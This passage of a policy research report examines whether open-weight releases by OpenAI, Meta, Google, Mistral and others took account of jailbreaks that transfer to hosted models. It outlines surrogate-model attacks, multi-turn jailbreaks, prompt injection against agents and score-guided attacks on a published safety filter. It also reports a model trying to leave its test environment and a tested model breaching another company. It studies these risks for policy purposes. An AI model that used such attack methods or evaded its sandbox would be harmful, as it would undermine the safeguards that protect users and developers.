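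Someone could have proposed a transfer test as an additional evaluation without breaking these rules, but it is unclear from the published record whether anyone did. In the card, OpenAI summarises the changes it made and the three high-urgency recommendations it turned down, but not the eight less urgent ones it didn't adopt. METR doesn't describe all of its own recommendations either.

One of the three suggestions that OpenAI rejected comes closer to transfer than anything else in the card. A reviewer proposed calculating how well someone could do by using closed and open models together, turning to the open model whenever the closed one refused. This would have measured how much gpt-oss could help with questions that a hosted model refuses. It isn't transfer, because the attacker takes the refused questions to another model instead of jailbreaking the hosted one. But the proposal shows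 that at least one reviewer was thinking about how an open-weight release might weaken the protection that hosted models provide.

OpenAI replied that the calculation wouldn't reveal much. Most of its biology tests use harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and its closed models already answered nearly all of them. With so few refusals to fill in, the combined score would have been almost the same as the closed model's own score. This is a reasonable objection to the proposed measurement, but it doesn't show that the underlying risk is small. A transfer test on those questions would have had the same problem, since the closed models answered nearly all of them without a jailbreak. But OpenAI could have studied both the combined score and jailbreak transfer using requests its hosted models were supposed to refuse, including those behind its jailbreak table and one of the biology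 benchmarks.

### Tests of transfer since the release

As soon as OpenAI released gpt-oss, it offered the public $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems in gpt-oss-20b, and promised to publish a report and a dataset of the confirmed findings. If jailbreaks transferred well, the contest could have uncovered weaknesses in OpenAI's hosted models too, and the dataset could have revealed them to attackers. OpenAI discusses neither possibility in its announcement. It says only that open models "complement our hosted models" by giving developers more tools. Its willingness to publish the findings might suggest that it wasn't worried about transfer, but it might also have intended to fix its hosted models first.

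Outside researchers took some time to test the question. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (December 2025) still leaves to future work whether failures found on gpt-oss-20b predict failures in GPT-4-class models, Claude or Gemini.

Two preprints report high rates of transfer from gpt-oss to OpenAI's hosted models. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), 36 of 40 attacks that had succeeded against gpt-oss-120b also worked on GPT-4o-mini, and 28 worked on GPT-5. In *MJ* (2026), an attacking model trained against gpt-oss-20b succeeded about 98% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini.

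These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The 40 attacks in *ContextualJailbreak* had all received the highest possible harm score against gpt-oss-120b, so the rates describe the best attacks, not typical ones. The researchers also used gpt-oss-120b to judge whether the attacks had worked. In *MJ*, the attacking model did just as well against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which comes from a different company. This suggests that it had learned to attack language models in general, and that its success had little to do with the similarity between OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-4.1-mini.

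A large public competition points the other way, although it tested prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the organisers' paper, reports that attacks found on robust models transferred widely, whereas attacks found on vulnerable models worked mainly on other vulnerable models. Open-weight models were generally among the more vulnerable. If jailbreaks behave the same way, the weaker safety of gpt-oss would make it easier to attack but less useful as a surrogate for the best-defended hosted models. The success against GPT-5 in *ContextualJailbreak* is some evidence against this inference.

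Neither preprint measures surrogate uplift from gpt-oss, which would require comparing it with open-weight models available before August 2025. The 98% figure could be almost entirely due to gpt-oss, or an attacker might have done equally well with an older DeepSeek model.

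## Meta's release decisions, from LLaMA to Muse

Zou and colleagues developed their 2023 jailbreaks on Vicuna and Guanaco, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's language model LLaMA. They warned Meta before publishing, so from that summer the company had reason to know that people could use models derived from its weights to attack other companies' hosted models. Meta later published several more generations of weights, so its record is a sensible place to look for a release that transfer influenced.

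### LLaMA and its successors

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers it approved. About a week later someone posted them online, where anyone could download them. In its 2024 comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, Meta described a "progressive approach" in which researchers received LLaMA first and the company acted on their feedback before moving to a commercial licence. That description omits the leak, which ended the restricted stage long before Meta offered the commercial licence.

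Keeping LLaMA among researchers would have done little to prevent jailbreak transfer. Academics built Vicuna, and academics made up much of the team that attacked it, so these were roughly the people Meta had meant to have the weights. Once the team published its attack texts, anyone with a chatbot account could paste them in. Restricting weights to researchers can limit what the public does with the model's output, but it can't stop the public from using jailbreaks that researchers publish.

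Llama 2 followed in July 2023 with a licence that allowed most commercial uses but prohibited others, such as planning activities that could kill or injure people. Meta says it examined the risks relevant to its own uses of the model and built in protections against them. For example, it excluded websites that commonly share personal information, such as LinkedIn, from the training data and trained the model to reveal less of that information. In its Llama 2 paper, Meta also said it was delaying a version with 34 billion parameters because it hadn't had time to red-team it sufficiently, which means having testers attack it in search of harmful behaviour. The stated safety concern was about the model itself, not about jailbreaks transferring to closed models.

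Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, all with downloadable weights. Meta told regulators that releasing in steps let it learn from researchers and gave it time to understand and reduce a new model's risks. It did not mention attacks on other companies' models in that explanation. The papers and model cards for Llama 2, 3 and 4 need a separate check before anyone records "none found" for those releases.

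### Did anything change after the warning?

Meta's later releases look less restricted than its earlier ones, the opposite of what would be expected if the 2023 results had made it more cautious about publishing weights. Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers, but it offered Llama 2 and its successors to almost anyone who accepted the licence. Its largest downloadable model also grew from 70 billion parameters in July 2023 to 405 billion a year later.

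Meta released Llama 2 in the same month that Zou and colleagues published their attack, so notice of it may have come too late to affect the release. Llama 3 came out nine months later, after Meta had cited the attack paper in its comment to regulators, so Meta knew about the attack when it released those weights.

This is modest evidence that transfer didn't restrain Meta in those years, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the company considered the problem. Meta could have tested Llama 3 as a surrogate, found nothing worrying, and released it on the same date.

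Late in 2023, within a few months of the warning, Meta announced two AI models and did not release the weights of either. One generated audio and the other reconstructed images from recordings of brain activity. Chatbot jailbreaks had no obvious bearing on either model, so the timing alone doesn't show that the warning led Meta to withhold the weights.

Meta also had less reason than its competitors to worry about jailbreak transfer. Its own chat assistant ran on Llama models, and an attacker could download a Llama model and work on it directly. If Llama 3 made closed models easier to jailbreak, that would harm OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which kept their weights private.

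### The releases Meta limited

The audio model was Audiobox, which generates speech and other sounds from a voice sample or a written description. Meta published a demonstration and a research paper but gave the model only to a small group of researchers, who were to study its applications and possible safeguards. It explained that such tools raise concerns about voice impersonation and other abuses, and that the safety research wasn't finished.

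Meta says only that it "similarly" did not open source the brain-decoding model. The word suggests a similar motive, and a tool that reconstructs what someone is looking at raises obvious privacy questions, but Meta doesn't state its reason. Meta named a specific danger when it limited the release of Audiobox, but the brain-decoding model shows that it doesn't always do so. Its silence about transfer is therefore a little less informative than the Audiobox case alone would suggest.

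In the same comment, Meta says that models it releases for research go through a privacy review and a process resembling that of the ethics boards that approve studies on human subjects. Researchers try to fix safety problems in the model, and where they can't yet do so, Meta limits the release of the weights. This general rule could cover a model that was dangerous mainly as a surrogate, but Meta's examples concern what people could do with a model's own abilities.

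Meta also told the agency that safety wasn't the only consideration. It said publishing a model might not make business sense, given estimates that training the next generation would cost more than $1 billion within a few years. So when Meta closed its best model two years later, it had already said it might do so for commercial reasons.

### What Meta's risk policy can stop

In February 2025 Meta adopted a policy on dangerous models. Under the policy, according to the entry *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) in AGORA, a catalogue of AI policy documents, Meta uses threat modelling and evaluations to decide who gets access to a model and whether to keep developing it.

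The policy starts from catastrophic outcomes. For chemical and biological weapons there are three, which the Effective Altruism Forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* lists:

- known weapons of medium impact spreading to people with low or moderate skills
- high-impact biological weapons, comparable to known agents, spreading to highly skilled people
- highly skilled people developing high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities

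Others concern cyberattacks, where the post's author thought the thresholds very high, and large-scale fraud.

Meta then asks how much a model would contribute to a scenario leading to one of these outcomes. IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems* reports that a model is a critical risk if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out the scenario, and a high risk if it would provide significant uplift without enabling it. According to TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*, Meta must stop developing a critical-risk model and must not release a high-risk one in its current state. Meta gives further thought to how to release a moderate-risk model.

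Attack transfer isn't one of these outcomes, but it could lead to one. Suppose another company's hosted model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and only its refusals prevent this. Meta then publishes a model that has no knowledge of biology but is an excellent surrogate, and attackers use it to find jailbreaks that get past those refusals. The new weights have given significant uplift towards the scenario, which should count as high risk. Testing Meta's model on biology questions would not reveal this risk.

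The critical level would be almost impossible to reach through jailbreak transfer, because attackers already have many open-weight models to practise on and no single release could be said to uniquely enable the attack. Even at the high level, Meta would have to measure how much its model, used as a surrogate, helps attackers jailbreak another company's product. The tests Meta has since reported for its Muse models do not measure this.

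### Muse Spark and the turn to closed weights

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay about what he called personal superintelligence. He wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns, which he didn't specify, and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

Meta launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model on April 8, 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls it a clean break from the Llama family, which had received a middling reaction from users and in independent rankings. Zuckerberg promised at the time that the Muse family would include new open source models.

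Sources give different reasons for Meta's decision to keep the weights private. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* says the company declined to release them "citing safety concerns". In August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that Meta would resume open releases now that its new research division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, was "up and running", which suggests that the gap in open releases resulted from a reorganisation. News agency AFP, in The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*, attributes the closed models to Zuckerberg's wish to compete more directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. These explanations could all be true.

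The safety concerns were probably about chemistry and biology. PulseAugur's *Meta AI releases Muse Spark safety report detailing risk assessments*, a machine-written summary and so a weak source, says that Meta found elevated chemical and biological risks and added safeguards before launch. Meta's later model card for a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, is consistent with this. It says Muse Spark 1.0 was rated moderate or lower for cyber risk and loss of control, so only chemistry and biology could have been rated higher.

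If that is right, Meta had an ordinary reason to keep the weights private, since anyone with them could fine-tune the safeguards away. PulseAugur also mentions findings on jailbreak robustness, which any developer of a hosted model would want to test.

Muse Spark did change Meta's interests, though. In the Llama years, Meta had no leading language model with private weights. From April 2026 it had one, and any open-weight model that helped people jailbreak Muse Spark would hurt Meta directly.

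### Muse Glimmer, distilled from a closed model

Four months later Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters that runs on a single graphics card. Its model card, reproduced on Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* page, describes it as "distilled from Muse Spark". Zou and colleagues suspected that a similar relationship made Vicuna a good surrogate for GPT-3.5, but in this case the closed model's developer made and released the smaller model itself.

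According to the card, Meta didn't have to assess Glimmer under its current policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, because Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it moderate or lower for chemical and biological risk, cyber risk and loss of control. It inferred the ratings for cyber risk and loss of control from Muse Spark's instead of testing Glimmer for them.

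Meta tested Glimmer on six chemistry and biology benchmarks of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. It compared the results with those of two open-weight models of similar size, Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, and a much larger one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 beat Glimmer on all six benchmarks, and Gemma beat it on four. On VCT, a test of practical virology, Glimmer scored 37.0%, Qwen 33.7%, Gemma 43.5% and Kimi K3 48.0%. Meta concluded that Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release", and it reached the same rating on a separate set of tests based on obstacles that real attackers face.

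This marginal-risk argument is fairly good for the danger it addresses, since people who want help with virology gain little from Glimmer if they can already download Kimi K3. But the comparison doesn't work for jailbreak transfer, because a surrogate's usefulness depends much more on how closely it resembles the target than on the knowledge it contains. Gemma and Qwen come from other companies. If Zou and colleagues were right about distilled copies, Glimmer could be the best available surrogate for attacking Muse Spark while ranking behind Gemma on most of the biology tests.

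That question remains open. Meta's card for Glimmer reports how often attacks on Glimmer itself succeeded. On a benchmark of attacks against AI agents, the rate was 28.4%, compared with 25.6% for Gemma and 40.3% for Qwen. The card does not report any attempt to use the successful attacks on Muse Spark, and it does not mention attacks on any other hosted model, from Meta or anyone else. The finding for Glimmer's card is therefore "none found". The omission is informative because the card covers misuse risks in some detail.

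Zuckerberg's essay, which Meta published on August 10, 2026, the day it released Glimmer, is the fullest statement of why the company returned to open weights. Zuckerberg argues that spreading AI widely prevents a few institutions from controlling it. He also wants the United States and its allies to lead in open source AI, and warns that slowing American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. He discusses cyberattacks and biological weapons at length, arguing that defenders will gain more than attackers if everyone has capable models. He does not discuss how secure hosted models are against attacks developed on open ones.

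Zuckerberg defends distillation, including learning from other developers' models, and says that the United States won't lead in open source if it restricts the practice. If American developers followed his advice and trained open-weight models on the outputs of hosted ones, the open models would also be closer surrogates for developing jailbreaks that transfer to the hosted ones. He discusses distillation only as a question of competition and access to knowledge.

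He also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. This could produce better evidence if the directors publish their criteria or reasons.

### The delay of the Muse agent

On September 15, 2026, Zuckerberg wrote on X that Meta had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security". ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces the post and describes Muse as an advanced AI model. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) identifies it as Meta's personal AI agent, which carries out tasks for users. Infobae is probably right, since Muse Spark had been available since April and Meta had been updating it.

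Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave safety as the reason for this delay. But he did so after the fact, while offering Muse as proof that a company could act responsibly by itself. Three days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for AI companies to slow down together. Zuckerberg's account also fits poorly with what Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, had said two weeks before. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Wang says that Meta had "not yet had to pause" any work to address safety concerns, although it had invested much more in safety.

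The two statements are compatible if Meta kept working on the agent while holding back its launch. The agent would read a person's messages and act on them, so anyone who could plant instructions in a message might be able to control it. Axios also reports that a Meta model under test breached another company after a contractor gave it internet access.

Attackers might well develop hidden instructions on an open-weight model before trying them on the agent, so "security" could in principle include transfer. The timing makes this a little less likely, because Meta published Glimmer in August, while work on the agent was continuing. The agent's name suggests but doesn't prove that it ran on a Muse Spark model. If it did, a company worried about surrogates would be unlikely to have released a distilled copy of that model just before the launch.

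### Muse Spark Open

On October 15, 2026, Meta released weights for a version of Muse Spark itself. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that it has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2, the predecessor of the model Meta had put on its own API in September.

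According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026), Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release because people can modify open-weight models and run them independently. Meta also said the model had met release criteria based on its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The stated reason for the extra training concerns modification of the open model, not jailbreak transfer to closed models. Extra refusal training on the open version doesn't protect hosted models from attacks developed on the open version, except perhaps by making the two slightly less alike.

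Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta promised in August to release these weights "in coming weeks". The release took a little over nine weeks. The extra safety training may account for some of that time. Meta may also have spent some of it checking whether jailbreaks found on the open version also worked on Muse Spark 1.3, though nothing Meta is reported to have said about the release suggests this. By October 15, Meta also had newer models to sell, having unveiled two closed ones, Wonder and Wonder Full, three days earlier. The Straits Times reports Meta's claim that they rival the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

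Publishing an older model once a better one is ready to replace it limits how much attackers can hurt the developer by using the published model as a surrogate, because the hosted model most like it is no longer the flagship. A company that simply wanted to give away a model that had lost most of its commercial value would follow the same schedule, so the timing alone doesn't show the motive. In the reported explanations for Muse Spark Open, Meta mentions only the risk that people will modify the model.

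## Google, Mistral and other open-weight developers

Like OpenAI and Meta, Google could be hurt by its own open-weight releases, because it sells access to its hosted Gemini models and publishes the weights of a smaller family, Gemma. Mistral, a French developer, has published the weights of some of its large models and kept others private. Chinese developers such as Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, and attacks developed on those models are more likely to hurt American companies than the developers themselves.

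### Gemma and Gemini

Google has had reason to consider jailbreak transfer since 2023, when Zou and colleagues jailbroke its hosted PaLM 2 and warned the company. More than two and a half years later, on April 2, 2026, it released the newest generation of Gemma, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026).

Gemma 4 would be a convenient surrogate for developing jailbreaks to use on closed models. Google DeepMind's download page, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and modify the model almost freely. Google DeepMind says it optimised the three larger versions, with 12, 26 and 31 billion parameters, for consumer graphics processors, so an attacker could search for jailbreaks on them at home.

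It's harder to say how closely Gemma 4 resembles Gemini. According to a blog guide, *Gemma 4* (2026), Google built it with the same research as its hosted Gemini 3 models. Google states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) that Gemma 4 "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Gemma 4 is therefore not a cut-down Gemini, but Google could still have trained it partly on Gemini's outputs, and that kind of relationship probably matters most for transfer. Vicuna wasn't a modification of GPT-3.5 either, yet Zou and colleagues suspected that training on ChatGPT's responses had made it a good surrogate.

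Most of what is known about Google's safety testing of Gemma concerns the model's own behaviour. Two machine-written summaries, *Gemma 4* and *MoE Architecture Delivers Dense-Like Speed at Scale*, together report that Google tested Gemma 4 without filters, found fewer policy violations than in Gemma 3, and used safety evaluations like those it runs on Gemini. These are weak sources, but if they are right, Google already has results for both families on similar tests and could check whether the inputs that break Gemma also break Gemini, much as OpenAI could have done with gpt-oss and o4-mini.

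Researchers at Cisco, a company that sells AI security products, discuss the previous generation, Gemma 3, in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025). They quote Google as describing "rigorous safety protocols" for the model and a "low risk level" for misuse. They also list Google among the developers that took steps to make malicious fine-tuning less likely. All of this concerns what people could do with Gemma itself.

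The technical reports for each Gemma generation and the full Gemma 4 card need a separate check before anyone records "none found" for Google.

Google might argue that one more surrogate model makes little difference to Gemini. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro and in xAI's hosted Grok 4.5. If attackers can find that many, Gemma 4 could be of little extra use to them as a surrogate. But this depends on how FAR.AI found the jailbreaks, which the article doesn't explain.

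### Mistral's open and hosted models

Mistral has alternated between closed and open-weight releases, and commercial reasons explain the pattern better than safety does. The first Mistral Large was a closed model available through an API. A summary of the launch, *Mistral Large*, describes it as second to GPT-4 among models available that way. In July 2024 Mistral published the weights of its successor, Mistral Large 2, under a licence that was free for research but required commercial users to buy a separate one.

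Three months later Mistral kept the weights of Ministral 3B private while publishing those of the larger Ministral 8B for research. A company worried about misuse would be more likely to hold back the larger of two similar models. Mistral may have seen more commercial value in a model small enough for phones and other devices, but this is a guess.

Mistral's newer releases are less restricted. The European Open Source AI Index lists Mistral Large 3 as a December 2025 release under the Apache 2.0 licence. When Mistral (2026) released Mistral Small 4 under the same licence in March, it explained the choice as "continuing our commitment to open, accessible, and customizable AI". That is a reason for open release in general, but it doesn't explain what Mistral checked about this model or what result would have changed its mind.

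Mistral had published little about safety by July 2025, when Özcan and colleagues contrasted it with companies that had extensive safety frameworks. They noted that Mistral provided only a framework for moderating inputs and no further capability testing. Chang and colleagues go further and say that Mistral, like Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not acknowledge safety or security in its technical reports. That isn't quite consistent with Mistral's warning, which they also quote, that Mistral Large 2 "does not have any moderation mechanisms". The warning acknowledged the issue and told customers that they would have to deal with it.

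Chang and colleagues attacked eight open-weight models, using one language model to write the attacks and another to judge the answers. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts and also ran longer conversations, in which the attacker could start with harmless questions and work towards a forbidden one. Single prompts succeeded against Mistral Large 2 about 22% of the time and conversations about 93% of the time, the highest rate of the eight. The lowest success rate for conversations was about 26%, against a version of Gemma 3 with only 1 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues credit Google's attention to safety for that difference, but such a small model might also be worse at producing the harmful content.

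The researchers attacked each open-weight model directly, so these tests didn't measure transfer, but they still help in judging marginal risk. Chang and colleagues never used the models' weights, yet their conversational attacks succeeded 64% of the time on average. Attackers who can succeed this often by sending messages alone may gain less from a surrogate model, although the best-defended hosted models would probably be harder to break than these eight.

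### Why Mistral Large 4 came out in two steps

On October 6, 2026, Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4, its largest model, with a trillion parameters. Developers could use it through Mistral's API but couldn't download it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* that Mistral would release the weights on October 27. In its own post, Mistral promised them only "by the end of the month".

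Mistral released the weights on October 29, according to same-day reports by Stanciuc (*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026) and Euronews (*Mistral releases latest AI model for download*, 2026). This was two days after the date given in the press but within the period Mistral had promised, so the delay needs no special explanation.

Mistral said in its October 6 post that the three-week gap would let cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities attack the model in realistic settings before anyone could download it. It gave them a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. Mistral Large 4 therefore counts as a staged release for a stated safety reason. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that Mistral would release the full weights after the security tests were complete, which makes the tests sound like a condition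 of the release. But Mistral announced when it would release the weights before it could have known the results, and its explanation of the gap didn't include any finding that would have led it to keep them private.

Mistral also used the time to improve the model. Reinforcement learning was still running when the preview opened, and over the next three weeks Mistral Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%. This complicates the safety reason because, unless Mistral kept giving the testers updated versions, they were examining a weaker model than the one it released.

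When Mistral published the weights, it wrote that it had worked with cybersecurity vendors to test the model's strengths in reproducing and patching vulnerabilities. That sounds more like a customer trial than a search for dangers, though the vendors may have done both.

Mistral did report one safety result with the release. It measured how often several open-weight models refused the cyber-related requests in three public collections of harmful prompts, and gave these averages:

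| Model | Malicious cyber requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview version | 95% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% |

The comparison is Mistral's own and covers only open-weight models. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of what a determined attacker could do with Mistral Large 4. It may still indicate the model's value as a surrogate. If jailbreaks behave like the attacks in the prompt injection competition, which transferred more widely from robust models, the open-weight models that refuse most reliably could be the most useful for attacking hosted ones. Mistral's figures are weak evidence for this, because a model can refuse a fixed set of prompts without resisting attacks designed for it.

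According to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*, Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that Mistral had expected this and was able to prevent it. This is a different danger from jailbreak transfer, and Mistral's controls over its own test environment won't protect anyone who runs a downloaded copy.

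### Jailbreaks as an argument for open weights

Mistral cites jailbreaks of other companies' hosted models as a reason to publish weights. It says that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on a test of reproducing and patching real vulnerabilities because they refuse the task. These refusals hinder defenders, who often have to reproduce a flaw to prove that it is real. Mistral says that attackers "increasingly jailbreak those same models", and concludes that defenders need a model with similar abilities that won't refuse them.

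The argument depends on attackers already getting much of what they want from hosted models. If they do, Mistral Large 4 adds less to the danger than its abilities suggest, and the refusals of hosted models mainly inconvenience people who follow the rules. However, a provider can cut off an attacker's access to a hosted model but not to a downloaded copy of Mistral Large 4.

Mistral also doesn't consider whether its model could help attackers find the next jailbreak of Claude or GPT-6 Astra. This omission is fairly informative, because the post was about a model whose weights Mistral was going to publish and it discussed jailbreaks of closed models, so the question would have fitted naturally. Mistral was also promoting a product, so it had little reason to raise a drawback that would mostly affect its competitors.

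Mistral says it trained Mistral Large 4 from scratch. But a developer can do that and still include another company's outputs in the training data, so the claim doesn't show how closely the model is related to American hosted models.

### Publishing the weights of a filter

Companies often use a separate classifier to screen what users send to a hosted model and what the model replies. In August 2026 Mistral published the weights of one, Shieldstral, which has 3 billion parameters.

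A jailbreak has to get past a moderation filter as well as the model behind it. Publishing the filter's weights could help attackers more directly than publishing a related chatbot, because the hosted product may use the same filter. This seems to be true of Shieldstral, which Mistral built partly to moderate inputs and outputs in Vibe, its own assistant, according to Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*.

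As the paper *Shieldstral* (2026) describes, the operator supplies some content and a yes/no question about it, such as whether it promotes violence. The model calculates a raw score for the answer "yes", z_yes, and another for "no", z_no. It then combines them into a safety score between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

By default, the filter flags anything with a score above 0.5.

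An attacker with Shieldstral's weights can see the exact score for each draft rather than only whether a message got through. If Vibe runs the published version, the attacker doesn't need transfer to get past the filter, because they are practising on the same model they are attacking.

The attacker still doesn't know what questions Mistral asks the filter in Vibe or what threshold it uses, and the finished text also has to persuade the chatbot to answer. Google warns in its *ShieldGemma model card* that ShieldGemma 2, its open-weight filter, is highly sensitive to how users word their safety principles, so an attack tuned to one wording might fail under another. But Mistral trained Shieldstral on many paraphrases of each question so that it would behave consistently when operators change the wording. This could unintentionally make a text that gets past one wording more likely to get past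 the others.

Mistral trained Shieldstral partly on known jailbreaks and taught it to flag them aggressively. This should help against attacks already in circulation, but not necessarily against new ones developed using the weights. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) discusses the filter's accuracy, flexibility and Apache 2.0 licence, but not what attackers could do with the weights. We found no evidence in this announcement that jailbreak transfer shaped the release decision.

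Ponak explains the open release by saying that safety tools should "run where you run, governed by your policy". Customers who host their own models need a filter they can run themselves, which is a reasonable case for publishing one. That reasoning doesn't explain why Mistral would use the same filter in its own product, or show whether the company considered keeping a private version for Vibe.

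### Z.ai and the other developers

Z.ai's record changed during 2026. The Next Web reports that the company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and didn't answer TechCrunch's questions about it. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish running the hacking benchmark.

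A model that doesn't refuse a request is of little use for developing jailbreaks for it, because the attacker has no refusal to bypass. GLM-5.2 was probably a bigger concern as a replacement for closed models than as a surrogate for developing attacks on them.

GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai delayed to strengthen its safety controls, refused 87% of malicious cyber requests in Mistral's comparison. Z.ai may have made progress since GLM-5.2, but the two models' results aren't directly comparable because SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks to carry out, while Mistral counted refusals of harmful prompts.

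For several other companies, the best available account is by Chang and colleagues. They report that Microsoft, like Google, OpenAI and Meta, described steps to make malicious fine-tuning less likely, and that Z.ai tested GLM-4.5 on safety benchmarks and admitted "room for improvement". They say Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't acknowledge safety or security at all. If so, those two companies can't have discussed transfer in the same reports. But Chang and colleagues summarised many documents in a few lines, and their description of Mistral was too sweeping, so the originals are worth checking. Their account also predates DeepSeek's V4 models.

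The latest cards from xAI, NVIDIA and Moonshot AI need the same check. NVIDIA also publishes cards for other companies' models that it hosts, but these are not the developers' explanations of their releases. For example, NVIDIA lists the testing data for Gemma 4 31B as "Undisclosed", which doesn't mean that Google did no testing.

### The record by model

The table includes only models for which there is some evidence of safety testing or of the reasons for the release. "Unchecked" means nobody should record a finding without consulting the developer's model card or technical report.

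| Model | Date | Safety testing or safety information | Reason given for the form of release | Transfer to hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Mistral warned that it had no moderation mechanisms | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 2024 | Steps against malicious fine-tuning, according to Chang and colleagues | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 2025 | Low risk of misuse, according to Google | Unchecked | Unchecked |
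| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 2025 | None acknowledged, according to Chang and colleagues | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | 2025 | Safety benchmarks, with "room for improvement" | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Mistral Small 4 | March 2026 | Unchecked | Commitment to open and customisable AI | Absent from the stated reason |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | April 2026 | Fewer policy violations than Gemma 3, according to machine-written summaries | Unchecked | Unchecked |
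| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 2026 | No published safety framework | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | August 2026 | Accuracy at recognising unsafe content | Users should be able to run safety tools under their own policies | None found in the announcement |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Delay announced August 2026 | Further tests and stronger controls during the delay | The model's hacking ability | Absent from the stated reason |
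| Mistral Large 4 | Preview October 6, weights October 29, 2026 | Outside attack testing, and a 96.6% refusal rate on malicious cyber requests | Time for outside testing before the weights became public | Absent from the stated reason |

The three 2026 entries whose stated reasons don't mention transfer are not equally informative. For Mistral Small 4, Mistral stated a general commitment to openness and gave no release criteria, so we can infer almost nothing from the omission about what the company considered. For Mistral Large 4, it described the testing it wanted before publication but no standard that the model had to meet. The outside testers might have examined transfer.

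GLM-5.3 is the strongest evidence against jailbreak transfer having shaped a release decision. Z.ai did not mention transfer in its stated reason for the delay or in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, though it may have applied other criteria to its own model.

Developers can differ this much because, as Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025, the industry has no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. They point out that one company can publish a model with minimal evaluation even if another would consider it too dangerous to release.

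## What developers told regulators

Companies that comment on a government's plans have to defend or criticise open weights in general. Their filings could therefore discuss a general problem such as jailbreaks that transfer between companies' models, even if no release document mentions it. The most useful consultation is the one the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) held in early 2024, about seven months after Zou and colleagues published their attack.

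President Biden had ordered a report on powerful models with widely available weights. In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its questions in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), with answers due March 27. NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that promotes open source software, puts the number at 362 in *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*.

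### What NTIA asked

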